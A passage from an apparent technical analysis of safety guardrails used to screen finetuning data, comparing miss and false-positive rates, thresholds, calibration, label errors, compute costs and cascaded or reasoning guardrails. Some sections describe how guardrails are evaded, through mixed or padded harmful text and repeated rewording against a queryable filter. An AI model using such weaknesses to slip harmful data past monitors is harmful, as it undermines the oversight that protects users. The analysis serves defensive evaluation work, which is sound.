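| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51 | 51 | 51 | 93 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70 | 99 | 99 | 77 | 48 |
| OpenAI's newer moderation model | 85 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 53 |
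| Azure Content Safety | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Coverage of different harms is very uneven. Some of the highest false-negative rates probably reflect policies that don't cover the harm, as the previous section explained, but a bank using such a guardrail could still have fraud instructions in its finetuning data go undetected.

Kang and colleagues also found that guardrails tend to err towards missing harmful content. Across the social media texts, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was only 0.479, so the guardrails missed more than half of the harmful texts on average. The recall average includes several guardrails that flagged almost nothing.

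Some guardrails err the other way. The benchmark has about as many harmless texts as harmful ones, so the false-positive rate a follows from the recall R and the F1 score:

a = 2R/F1 − 1 − R

For Granite Guardian 3B, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 4% on finance but 48% on messaging. Its miss rate on messaging is low because it flags so many texts, including nearly half of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 2 missed only 13% of the harmful legal texts, fewer than any of the other 18 guardrails, but its false-positive rate by the same formula is about 92%. A provider that chose it for its low miss rate would lose almost all of a customer's data on legal topics, at least if the harmless data resembled the benchmark's difficult harmless texts.

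The same calculation weakens the paper's conclusion that larger guardrails aren't reliably better. The main evidence is that Llama Guard 3-1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B version, 0.485 against 0.423. But on messaging, the 1B model flagged 44% of the harmful texts and about 45% of the harmless ones, and the two rates are similarly close in the other domains. It therefore did little better than guessing, perhaps because of how the test presented the texts. Guessing earns an F1 of about 0.5 on balanced data, which is higher than the score of a guardrail that flags little but is usually right. The other comparison, between Granite Guardian 3B and 5B, partly reflects a difference in strictness. On messaging, the 3B model missed 18% of the harmful texts and the 5B model missed 35%, but the 3B model also flagged about 48% of the harmless texts, compared with about 23% for the 5B model.

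*FanarGuard* (2025) compares sizes more cleanly. The PolyGuard family of filters, which is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, had an average F1 over five datasets of 0.73 with half a billion parameters, 0.78 with 7 billion and 0.79 with 8 billion. ShieldGemma 9B scored 0.69, below even the smallest PolyGuard filter. Size seems to help a little within a family, but differences in training and policy can easily outweigh it.

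### The threshold

A guardrail's false-negative rate depends on its threshold. Suppose a guardrail gives ten harmful texts these probabilities of being safe: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.97. It gives ten harmless texts probabilities of 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and, for the last four, 0.99.

| Threshold for "safe" | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
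|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.95 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

A guardrail's false-negative rate depends on the threshold at which it flags content, so a tester could honestly report 30%, 20% or 10% for the same model. Two guardrails can only be compared fairly at the same false-positive rate or over the whole range of thresholds.

Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. Raising the threshold for accepting content as safe from 0.5 to 0.75 would therefore change few verdicts, and a provider that wanted far fewer misses might have to raise it to 0.99 or higher.

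That confidence is often unjustified. Liu and colleagues sorted verdicts into groups B_m by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

For Llama Guard 3, it averaged 16% on prompts and 24% on responses. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides both token scores by a constant. This makes the probabilities more realistic, but the higher score stays higher, so no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes. It also leaves the texts ranked in the same order, so it can't improve the trade-off between misses and false positives.

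Some guardrails offer a choice of strictness instead of a numerical threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. NVIDIA's Aegis comes in two versions that differ in how they treat texts marked "needs caution". In Kang and colleagues' tests, the Defensive version missed 39% of the harmful finance texts and the Permissive version missed 68%. Both flagged about 1% of the harmless finance texts, so the stricter version was better on finance. On messaging, they missed 29% and 51% of the harmful texts, and the stricter version flagged somewhat more harmless ones. A published rate for Aegis or Qwen3Guard is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version or mode was tested.

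A monitor's miss rate at 1% false positives depends on which harmless text is used to set its threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Getting the LMSYS rate down to 1% meant loosening the thresholds until they flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts, and loosening a threshold can only raise the miss rate.

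### What the guardrail reads, and how software reads its answer

Many published false-negative rates cover only prompts, but a provider has to screen responses too. Guardrails often do better with more context. In Kang and colleagues' tests, 12 of 14 guardrails scored higher on conversations than on single statements or instructions when the topic was code, and 13 of 14 did when it was cybersecurity.

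Screening the request and response together can also cause errors. Llama Guard 3 flagged 35.3% of the harmless HarmBench responses, probably because many were safe replies to harmful requests and it reacted to the request. In finetuning data, this mistake would remove useful refusals. Yang and colleagues may have shown the guardrails only the questions, in which case their rates may not apply to a provider that screens questions and responses together.

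A guardrail's performance also depends on who wrote the response. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on ten chat models' replies to attack prompts, and its F1 ranged from 60.0% on Llama 2's replies to 91.2% on Starling's. This range overstates the effect, because each model contributed only 33 to 69 replies and F1 depends on how many of them were harmful. All the replies came from chat models, so the guardrail could do better or worse on human writing.

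A guardrail's accuracy can depend as much on the instruction that accompanies the text as on the text itself. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested five guardrails with seven instruction templates. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only one percentage point.

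Guardrails sometimes give no usable verdict. In Young's tests, Granite Guardian 3.2-5B labelled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts safe, but it failed to flag about half of them. For the other unflagged prompts, its output presumably contained no verdict that the software could read. In 11% of all cases, it answered the request as a chatbot would. With this guardrail, a pipeline that keeps everything not marked "unsafe" would therefore have a false-negative rate of about 50%, while one that keeps only what is marked "safe" would have a rate of 12.5%.

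### Errors in the labels

A test set's labels may be wrong, and wrong labels usually make a good guardrail look worse. Let e be the share of supposedly harmful examples that are really harmless, b the guardrail's true false-negative rate and a its false-positive rate. If the guardrail treats the mislabelled examples like other harmless text, then

measured rate = (1−e)·b + e·(1−a)

If a guardrail misses 3% of harmful examples and flags 5% of harmless ones, and 10% of the examples labelled harmful are actually harmless, its measured false-negative rate is 12.2%, about four times the true rate. If the same false-positive and labelling error rates applied to Yang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o's measured 26% would correspond to a true rate of about 18%. The 10% is hypothetical. PureBad probably has few wrong labels, because Granite Guardian missed only 3% of its examples and would have missed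 more if many were harmless, unless it flags harmless text very readily.

Label errors can also make a guardrail's false-negative rate look too low. A guardrail trained on labels from the same annotators as the test set may repeat their mistakes, which the test then counts as correct. BeaverDam's 8% false-negative rate on BeaverTails may be understated for this reason.

Poly-Guard labels each text according to the instructions given to the model that wrote it. If the model was told to break a rule but wrote something innocuous, a guardrail that correctly called the text safe would be scored as a false negative. When people do the labelling, the agreement between them gives some indication of how reliable the labels are. Young reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for 145 new prompts, on a scale that measures agreement beyond chance and where 1 is perfect. That is high, but annotators can agree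 on a label that is wrong under a provider's own policy.

### Prompts the guardrail may have seen before

Developers often train guardrails on public datasets, and the same or very similar examples may appear in a benchmark. The guardrail can then score well by recognising them. Young looked for signs of this by comparing accuracy on 1,300 public prompts with accuracy on the 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and every other guardrail also did worse on the new prompts.

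The comparison needs a correction because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that rarely flags anything gets harmless prompts right, so it looks much better on the public set. Young reports accuracy separately for harmful and harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate the share of harmful prompts that each guardrail failed to flag. The estimate assumes that each guardrail was as accurate on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall.

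| Guardrail | Accuracy, public (%) | Accuracy, new (%) | Harmful not flagged, public (%) | Harmful not flagged, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 9 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 15 | 62 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 17 | 56 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 50 | 51 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 67 | 75 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 78 | 81 |

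Llama Guard 3-8B's 26-point fall in accuracy shrinks to a difference of about 3 points, well within the 8-point margin of error for the new prompts. But the drop is real and very large for the three guardrails that did best on the public prompts.

The drop still doesn't prove that the guardrails had seen the public prompts in training, as Young acknowledges. He wrote the new prompts to be hard to detect, with harmful aims presented as business or research. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database, which an honest vendor might also ask. A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts as blunt as the old ones. For a provider, the cause matters less than the size of the drop, since a customer's harmful examples may also be new to the guardrail and may look like ordinary business.

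### From a published rate to a customer's file

A provider can use a published false-negative rate more safely if it is broken down by type of harm. If q_j is the share of a customer's harmful examples that belong to type j, and b_j is the guardrail's false-negative rate on that type, the overall rate is the sum of q_j·b_j over all types. WildGuard missed 50% of Poly-Guard's harmful code texts and 14% of its harmful cybersecurity texts. At those rates, it would miss about 43% of the harmful examples in a file if four-fifths of them concerned code and the rest cybersecurity, and about 21% if the shares were reversed. The provider rarely knows these shares in advance, so it can at best calculate a range.

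High published false-negative rates are more informative than low ones. If a guardrail misses 99% of the harmful finance texts in a careful test, a bank has good reason not to rely on it. A rate of 3% could be due to a good guardrail, blunt examples, a strict threshold or familiar test data. Rankings carry over somewhat better than the rates. Granite Guardian missed fewer harmful examples than Llama Guard 3 8B on PureBad and in all of Poly-Guard's domains, though often with more false positives. However, the misleading ending on PureBad reversed the order.

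Even an accurate false-negative rate doesn't show how much the misses matter. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that monitors caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. If guardrails behave the same way on training data, many of the examples they miss would be less damaging ones, which the model would have answered even before finetuning. But the study covers only live requests, and nobody seems to have checked this on finetuning data.

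A provider can get a more relevant rate by testing the guardrail on data like its customers'. The obvious method is to read a random sample of the examples the guardrail kept, but leaks are rare, so the sample must be large. In the lock firm's case, 18 of about 9,560 conversations were leaks, and a reviewer who read 500 would find none of them about 39% of the time. If a reviewer reads N examples and finds nothing harmful, the leaked share is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence, so ruling out a share of 0.19% would take about 1,600 conversations with no leaks.

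A quicker method is to write harmful examples in the customer's style and count how many the guardrail misses. If it misses 36 of 200, the estimated false-negative rate is 18%, give or take about 5 points. This only measures harms the provider thought to include, so it works best alongside reading some of the real data.

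## What does a stronger guardrail cost?

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* says that stronger guardrails can help but often bring "added computational or access costs". A guardrail usually needs little compute compared with finetuning, unless it is much larger than the model being finetuned or writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Access costs are harder to quantify because they include sending private data to another company and relying on filters that customers can't inspect. A stricter guardrail also throws out harmless data. Only weak evidence supports the paper's assumption that a stronger guardrail is a larger or more expensive one.

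### Compute compared with the training run

A model with G parameters needs about 2·G operations to read one token, roughly a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this rule to estimate that a model with 4 billion parameters needs 8 billion operations per token. Training takes about three times as many, because the software also works backwards through the model to compute gradients, and it repeats this on every pass over the data. For D tokens, a trained model of N parameters and E passes:

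guardrail = 2·G·D

training = 6·N·D·E

guardrail / training = G / (3·N·E)

The number of tokens cancels, so the relative cost is the same for small and large files. The table gives it for three passes.

| Model being finetuned | 2-billion guardrail | 8-billion guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 22% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 3% | 11% |
| 70 billion | 0.3% | 1.3% |

LoRA raises these shares by about half because it freezes the original weights. Training skips their gradients and takes about 4·N operations per token instead of 6·N, so the 8-billion-parameter guardrail adds 17% to the compute needed to finetune a model of its own size. The guardrail's instructions also add compute. If a 500-token policy precedes a 250-token conversation, the guardrail processes three times as much text as the model trains on, unless the software caches its work on the policy.

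Training a model with only 1 billion parameters is cheap, so even 89% of that cost is a modest sum. The cost matters more to a provider that runs thousands of small jobs.

### Measured times

A guardrail takes little time to give a single verdict per example. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama Guard 3-8B over the 5,083 prompts of ToxicChat in 149 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU. That is 29 milliseconds per prompt, or about 5 minutes for 10,000. If the lock firm's conversations are longer than ToxicChat's prompts, they would take longer to check, but probably not long enough to delay a finetuning job much.

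*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* weights each part of a response separately during training, so it needs a guardrail score every few words. This takes longer than scoring each response once. The table shows how many minutes two Granite Guardian models took to score 100 examples on eight A40 GPUs.

| Guardrail and data | Every word | Every 5 words | Every 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
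| 2B on PureBad | 1.92 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 8B on PureBad | 4.61 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| 2B on GSM8K | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 8B on GSM8K | 3.35 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Scoring 100,000 examples like those in PureBad every five words would take about 7 hours with the smaller guardrail and 23 hours with the larger one. The same number of mathematics problems would take about 4 and 11 hours. These are rough projections from only 100 examples. On PureBad, scoring a third as often cut the larger guardrail's time by only a third, so some of the time doesn't depend on the number of scores. A long job might spread that part over more examples and take less time than projected.

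The larger guardrail has four times as many parameters but took only about two and a half to three times as long. The paper suggests that a provider can also avoid much of the delay by scoring one batch while the model trains on the previous one.

### Sending only the hard cases to a large guardrail

Most examples are easy enough for a small guardrail. On the responses in WildGuardMix, Lee and colleagues found only 5.27% of cases where Llama Guard 3-8B was right and the 1B version was wrong. If a provider could send exactly those cases to the 8B version and the rest to the 1B version, F1 would be 0.815, compared with 0.670 for the 1B version alone and 0.709 for the 8B alone. The combination would beat the larger guardrail because the smaller one is sometimes right where the larger one is wrong.

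SafeRoute approximates this with a router, a small neural network that predicts when the larger guardrail will correct the smaller one. The router uses the smaller guardrail's activations at the last token, which are already computed for its verdict, so routing adds almost no computation. Sending on every case where the smaller guardrail has low confidence is simpler but worked less well, because that low confidence doesn't show whether the larger guardrail would classify the case correctly.

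Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much imperfect routing can cost:

R(router) ≤ R(perfect routing) + M·√P(wrong route)

R is the average classification loss, and M is the root-mean-square difference between the two guardrails' losses. The bound is loose, since it allows a gap as large as a fifth of M when only 4% of examples are misrouted.

SafeRoute's router sent about a fifth of the examples to the 8B guardrail. Average F1 over six test sets was 0.755, about the same as using the 8B guardrail for everything. On ToxicChat, SafeRoute took about half as long as the 8B guardrail. Part of that time went to the 1B guardrail, which has to read every example.

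F1 doesn't show an important difference between the two guardrails. The table gives the percentage of harmful texts each guardrail misses, then the percentage of harmless texts it flags, both calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Test set | 1B alone | 8B alone | SafeRoute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix prompts | 31 / 12 | 35 / 4 | 32 / 4 |
| ToxicChat | 45 / 15 | 50 / 4 | 43 / 5 |
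| OpenAI Moderation | 20 / 27 | 22 / 9 | 17 / 15 |
| WildGuardMix responses | 34 / 6 | 38 / 3 | 36 / 2 |
| HarmBench | 14 / 26 | 13 / 16 | 10 / 18 |

The 8B guardrail missed more harmful texts than the 1B guardrail on four of these five sets, but it flagged far fewer harmless ones. At ToxicChat's rates, switching from the 1B to the 8B guardrail would keep about 1,100 more of the lock firm's harmless conversations but let through about five more harmful ones. The 8B guardrail is probably still the better classifier, and with a stricter threshold it might make fewer errors of both kinds than the 1B guardrail. But switching to it at the default threshold could make the finetuned model less safe.

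### Anthropic's two generations of classifiers

The most detailed figures on reducing a guardrail's compute use and refusals come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These protect deployed chatbots from requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. The first generation added 23% to the compute needed to run the chatbot and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

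Cunningham and colleagues describe a second-generation design that uses less compute. The table compares four systems on compute (with the first-generation design set to 100), refusals of production traffic, and serious weaknesses that human attackers found per thousand attempts.

| System | Compute | Refusals (%) | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 100 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
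| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038 | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

The refusal rate in the first row is lower than the 0.38% reported for the original system, so the two figures probably come from different versions or settings. If the 23% overhead applied to the version in the table, the system with the lowest overhead would add less than 1%. That system also did best against attackers. However, they found one serious weakness in it and five in the two-classifier system, which is too few to rank the two with confidence.

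The two-classifier system is a cascade, in which a small classifier checks everything and a larger one checks only what the small one flags. If the small one uses C₁ compute per example, the large one uses C₂, and the small one flags a share r of examples, the average compute per example is C₁ + r·C₂. Anthropic's small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and flagged about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used about 43% as much compute as running the large one on everything. Newer models and better engineering contributed much of the remaining saving in the table.

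The same design would work for finetuning data, with one serious limitation. The large classifier never sees an example that the small one labels safe. If the small one misses a share b₁ of harmful examples and the large one misses a share b₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

b₁ + (1 − b₁)·b₂

With 2% and 10%, that comes to 11.8%. The small classifier therefore needs a very strict threshold, which is practical because its false positives only lead to a second check. SafeRoute doesn't have this limitation, since its router can also send the larger guardrail examples that the small one would have labelled safe. A cascade also saves nothing on a file like PureBad if the small classifier flags every example, because the provider then has to run both classifiers on the whole file.

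### Reusing the main model

The last system in the table replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the chatbot already computes when it answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than a separate 4-billion-parameter guardrail. In their system, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the next stage.

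A provider screening finetuning data would have no activations from a chat to reuse, because nobody is chatting with the model yet. It would have to run the original model over the file once, which takes 1/(3·E) of the compute of full training, where E is the number of training passes, or 11% for three passes. Training also computes activations, but it changes the weights as it runs, so a probe fitted to the original model might become unreliable.

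In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperanca and colleagues (2024) reuse the main model in another way. They add a small set of LoRA weights that adapt its internal features for moderation, and a separate path leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. They report 100 to 1,000 times fewer extra parameters than existing guardrails, with no loss of accuracy. This mainly saves memory. At two bytes per parameter, a separate guardrail of 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, while added weights a hundredth of that size take up 160 megabytes. The saving matters on phones, which they designed the method for. It matters much less in a data centre that can load the guardrail, screen the file and unload the guardrail before training starts.

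### Small guardrails

With good training data, a small guardrail can outperform a much larger one. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-million-parameter guardrail built at Apple. In an early comparison, it had a higher F1 than a 7-billion-parameter model on WildGuard's test set (0.793 against 0.735) and on ToxicChat, though both models scored poorly on ToxicChat.

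They then looked for training examples that were hard for the small guardrail, and discarded the hardest because many were probably mislabelled. They finetuned a larger model on the rest, used it to write 10,000 new examples in the same style, and trained the guardrail on those. The final guardrail scored 0.848 on WildGuard, compared with 0.758 for the best published model they cite, but only 0.615 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with 0.814. Its training data included WildGuard's training set but not OpenAI's, which may partly explain the difference.

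On ToxicChat, the extra training lowered F1 from 0.686 to 0.572 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.737 to 0.783. The guardrail got better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but its default threshold was now in the wrong place. Choosing a new threshold takes almost no work and might have restored the lost F1.

Encoders are another design that needs little compute. An encoder reads the whole text at once and outputs a category without generating any tokens. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one with 300 million parameters that processes up to 16 times as many texts per second as guardrails built on text-generating models. Compressing a guardrail also lowers its hardware requirements. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, shrank Llama Guard 3-1B to 440 megabytes, about a seventh of its original size, and report comparable or better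 moderation scores. The compressed model runs on an ordinary Android phone.

### Guardrails that reason before judging

Some newer guardrails write an explanation before giving a verdict. This is slow because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write new ones one at a time. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per example for several designs. The last column of the table extends these figures to 100,000 examples.

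| Guardrail | F1 on prompts | F1 on responses | Milliseconds | Hours for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 68.8 | 65.1 | 29 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B (loose) | 80.7 | 78.0 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (loose) | 83.7 | 79.1 | 64 | 1.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.0 | 81.0 | 792 | 22 |
| RealGuard-8B | 82.8 | 81.6 | 57 | 1.6 |

GuardReasoner generates about 270 tokens of reasoning per example and takes 27 times as long as Llama Guard 3-8B. It is much more accurate than Llama Guard, but so is Qwen3Guard-0.6B, which generates no reasoning and has less than a tenth as many parameters. The accuracy gap between GuardReasoner and Llama Guard is therefore weak evidence for the value of reasoning, since their training data also differs.

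Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, ran a cleaner test by training the same 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without written reasoning. Average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. When Na had a reasoning guardrail redo its reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. This suggests that the verdict is usually fixed before the guardrail writes any reasoning, and that the reasoning mostly justifies it.

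Na's own guardrail, LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, scored 82.90, slightly higher than GuardReasoner-1B's 82.05. Na estimates that it needs about a hundredth of the compute. The estimate assumes that the reasoning model rereads the whole input for every token it generates, which overstates the difference if the software stores its earlier work, as it normally does. Reasoning still makes a guardrail much slower. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds per example for a guardrail that generates arguments for both verdicts before choosing, and 0.067 seconds for a version that doesn't reason. It also cites earlier work in which limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the added delay from 171% to 35%.

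LeanGuard could miss harmful content in long training conversations because it reads at most 512 tokens. It matched GuardReasoner-1B with this limit, but Na points out that most benchmark texts are short or reveal the harm early. In a long support conversation, the harmful answer could come after the cut-off. A provider would have to split such conversations into pieces, which can separate an answer from the question that makes it harmful.

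Reasoning may be more useful when the policy is complicated or changes often, and Na's tests don't cover that case. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail with 4 billion parameters that decides for each policy whether to reason. On policies supplied at run time, it scored 88.2, close to the 88.8 of a general model with 26 billion parameters. When it was trained without a special reward, it learned to reason nearly every time.

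Other designs keep the reasoning but don't write it out. RealGuard passes its internal state back into itself a few times and then gives a verdict, which makes it about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner at the same size. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar speed-up of 12.9 times. RealGuard can also write an explanation on request, which takes about a quarter of a second. A finetuning provider needs explanations mainly for flagged examples, and it could get them for all 442 of the lock firm's flagged examples in under two minutes.

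### Fees, licences and private data

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* cites two papers for its remark about costs, SafeRoute and LoRA-Guard, and both are mainly about compute and memory. Researchers have studied access costs much less.

If a provider pays $2.50 per million tokens for a commercial model, judging 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each, including the instructions, costs $125. That is small for one job, but an open guardrail could do the same work in an hour or so on a single GPU. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, though it missed far more of the BeaverTails pairs than GPT-4o did.

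IBM releases its open guardrail, Granite Guardian, under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any commercial use. Meta's licence for Llama Guard 3 has more conditions, including a separate agreement for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Few finetuning providers are that large, but they still need a legal review of the terms.

Privacy can rule out a commercial guardrail. The lock firm's conversations may contain names, addresses and details of when people are away from home. If the finetuning provider sends them to another company for screening, they could leak from there too, and the firm's contracts or data protection law may forbid sharing them. A hospital or bank would have stronger reasons to refuse. A guardrail that runs on the provider's own machines avoids this problem, though it may be slightly less accurate.

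### Filters that customers can't inspect

A commercial service can also change its model or thresholds without telling customers. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) names OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Amazon's guardrails as examples of efficient general-purpose services that often lack transparency. Customers notice the lack of transparency when a service rejects a finetuning file and they can't work out why.

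In the forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer describes running every example through OpenAI's public moderation endpoint, which flagged almost nothing. OpenAI's finetuning service still rejected the file. The error message gave two possible reasons: too many examples that violated the usage policies, or an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. The first reason suggests that OpenAI limits the number of violations in the whole file, and the second suggests that it assesses what the file would teach a model. The public endpoint checks one text at a time, so it can't reproduce either check.

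*Fine-tuning blocked* reports that no example in the developer's file exceeded even a much stricter threshold of 0.001 on the public endpoint. The developer had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble, but OpenAI blocked it for the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. If this account is right, the checks depended on the model as well as the data.

In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) reports that Microsoft's service rejected a file for violence, with an error message that left the space for the harmful lines blank. Cohen removed everything that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged, but Microsoft rejected the file again. The data included dialogue from films and television, so Microsoft's filter may have correctly classified it as violent. Cohen's published script also sets a threshold of 0.001 but never uses it, so the script removed only what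 OpenAI flagged at its own, much less strict cut-offs.

These individual reports show that when a file is rejected without a list of faulty lines, the customer's job fails and they have to guess what to delete. The reports don't show how often this happens, because people whose files pass have no reason to post about it.

Providers have a reason for some of this secrecy, since an attacker who can query the exact filter can keep rewording harmful examples until they pass. A provider could reduce that risk by telling customers which lines it flagged but not their scores, and by limiting how often they can resubmit.

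### Harmless data lost to a stricter threshold

A provider can reduce misses at no extra compute cost by demanding a higher probability of safety, but it pays in harmless examples. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false-negative rate by Δb and raises the false-positive rate by Δa. If a share p of the file is harmful, the number of harmless examples lost for each leak avoided is

(1 − p)·Δa / (p·Δb)

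At the lock firm, where p is 1%, a new threshold might catch 10 percentage points more of the harmful examples and flag 2 points more of the harmless ones. It would stop 10 leaks and discard 198 harmless conversations, or about 20 for each leak stopped. If only 0.1% of the file were harmful, it would discard about 200 for each leak stopped.

Whether a stronger guardrail is worthwhile depends on what the model would have learned from the lost examples. In the experiment that mixed PureBad into GSM8K, filtering with Granite Guardian didn't hurt the model's mathematics. Accuracy was 34.65% with the filter and 32.98% without it. But this was an easy case, because any reasonable guardrail flags little grade-school mathematics. A health charity that uploads advice-line transcripts could lose the conversations its chatbot most needs to learn from.

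Guardrails also differ greatly in how many harmful texts they catch when a provider can tolerate very few false positives. Na set each guardrail's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guardrail only 10.1%, although their ordinary F1 scores were almost equal. The reasoning guardrail gives nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, so its scores barely distinguish the clearest cases from the rest. At those rates, each guardrail would discard 99 of the lock firm's harmless conversations, but LeanGuard would let through 55 harmful ones and the reasoning guardrail 90.

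### Are stronger guardrails larger or more expensive?

Size and price are poor guides to how much a guardrail misses. The Granite Guardian models with 2, 5 and 8 billion parameters all missed 3% of PureBad. GPT-4o missed only 2 percentage points fewer of the BeaverTails pairs than WildGuard, a free model with 7 billion parameters. In Liu, Li and colleagues' table, Qwen3Guard-8B scores only 1 to 3 points higher than the smallest version, though it has 13 times as many parameters.

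Two small guardrails may be a better choice than one large one. If a provider drops everything that either of them flags, a harmful example gets through only when both miss it. Llama Guard 3-1B alone misses 15% of PureBad, but it and Granite Guardian-3.1-2B together would miss about 0.5% if their errors were independent, and at most 3% otherwise. Running both takes about 4% of the compute needed for three training passes on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 11% for a single 8-billion-parameter guardrail. However, the provider would also lose every harmless example that either one flags.

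The benefit of combining guardrails depends on their making different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier together stopped more attacks than two separate classifiers did. The probe's scores also agreed less with the classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Guardrails from different developers, trained on different data, may complement each other for the same reason, though nobody seems to have tested this on finetuning data.

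Labelling may be the largest expense for a provider whose customers' data looks unlike any benchmark. LeanGuard reached an F1 of 81.43 with a quarter of its training data, which is still about 32,000 examples. Labelling them at 30 seconds each would take a person more than 260 hours. The labels don't have to be perfect, because LeanGuard's F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56 when Na corrupted 30% of them at random. A language model could label the data more cheaply, but its errors would probably be repeated mistakes of the same kind rather than random ones, and the new guardrail could learn to miss the same examples as the language model.

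## Can training be made to tolerate missed examples?

Training can be made to tolerate missed examples to some extent. A provider can keep every example, rather than deleting the flagged ones, and use the guardrail's score to set how strongly the model learns from each part of it. In the main experiment on this idea, the finetuned model stayed about as safe as the original even with a guardrail that missed 18% of the harmful data. The method gives little direct protection against an example that the guardrail confidently scores as safe throughout, and the theorem published with it doesn't explain how misses cause harm. Two other groups have since tested the method, one with fairly good results and one with bad ones. The models in all this work had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

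### One verdict for a mixed example

Suppose the lock firm's leaked conversation is 400 words long. Of these, 40 explain how to get into the neighbour's flat, and the rest are about cylinder sizes and delivery dates. A filter either keeps or drops the whole conversation. If it drops the conversation, the firm loses 360 useful words, and if it keeps it, the model trains on the 40 harmful ones at full weight. No threshold can fix this, because the harmful and useful parts need different treatment.

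Mixed examples are also harder to classify. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on texts with growing amounts of filler and found that accuracy depended on the text's length and on whether the decisive words came first, in the middle or last. People can exploit this weakness. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, deliberately mixed text raised one guardrail's miss rate on PureBad from 3% to 34% and cut the finetuned model's AdvBench safety score from 79.23 to 14.81.

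### Scoring a response as it grows

The same paper proposes using the guardrail differently, to score a response in stages. The provider gives the guardrail the prompt and the first few words of the response, then converts the guardrail's scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability. The provider adds a few more words and repeats the step until the response ends. The paper calls the resulting series of probabilities the STAR score, for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response.

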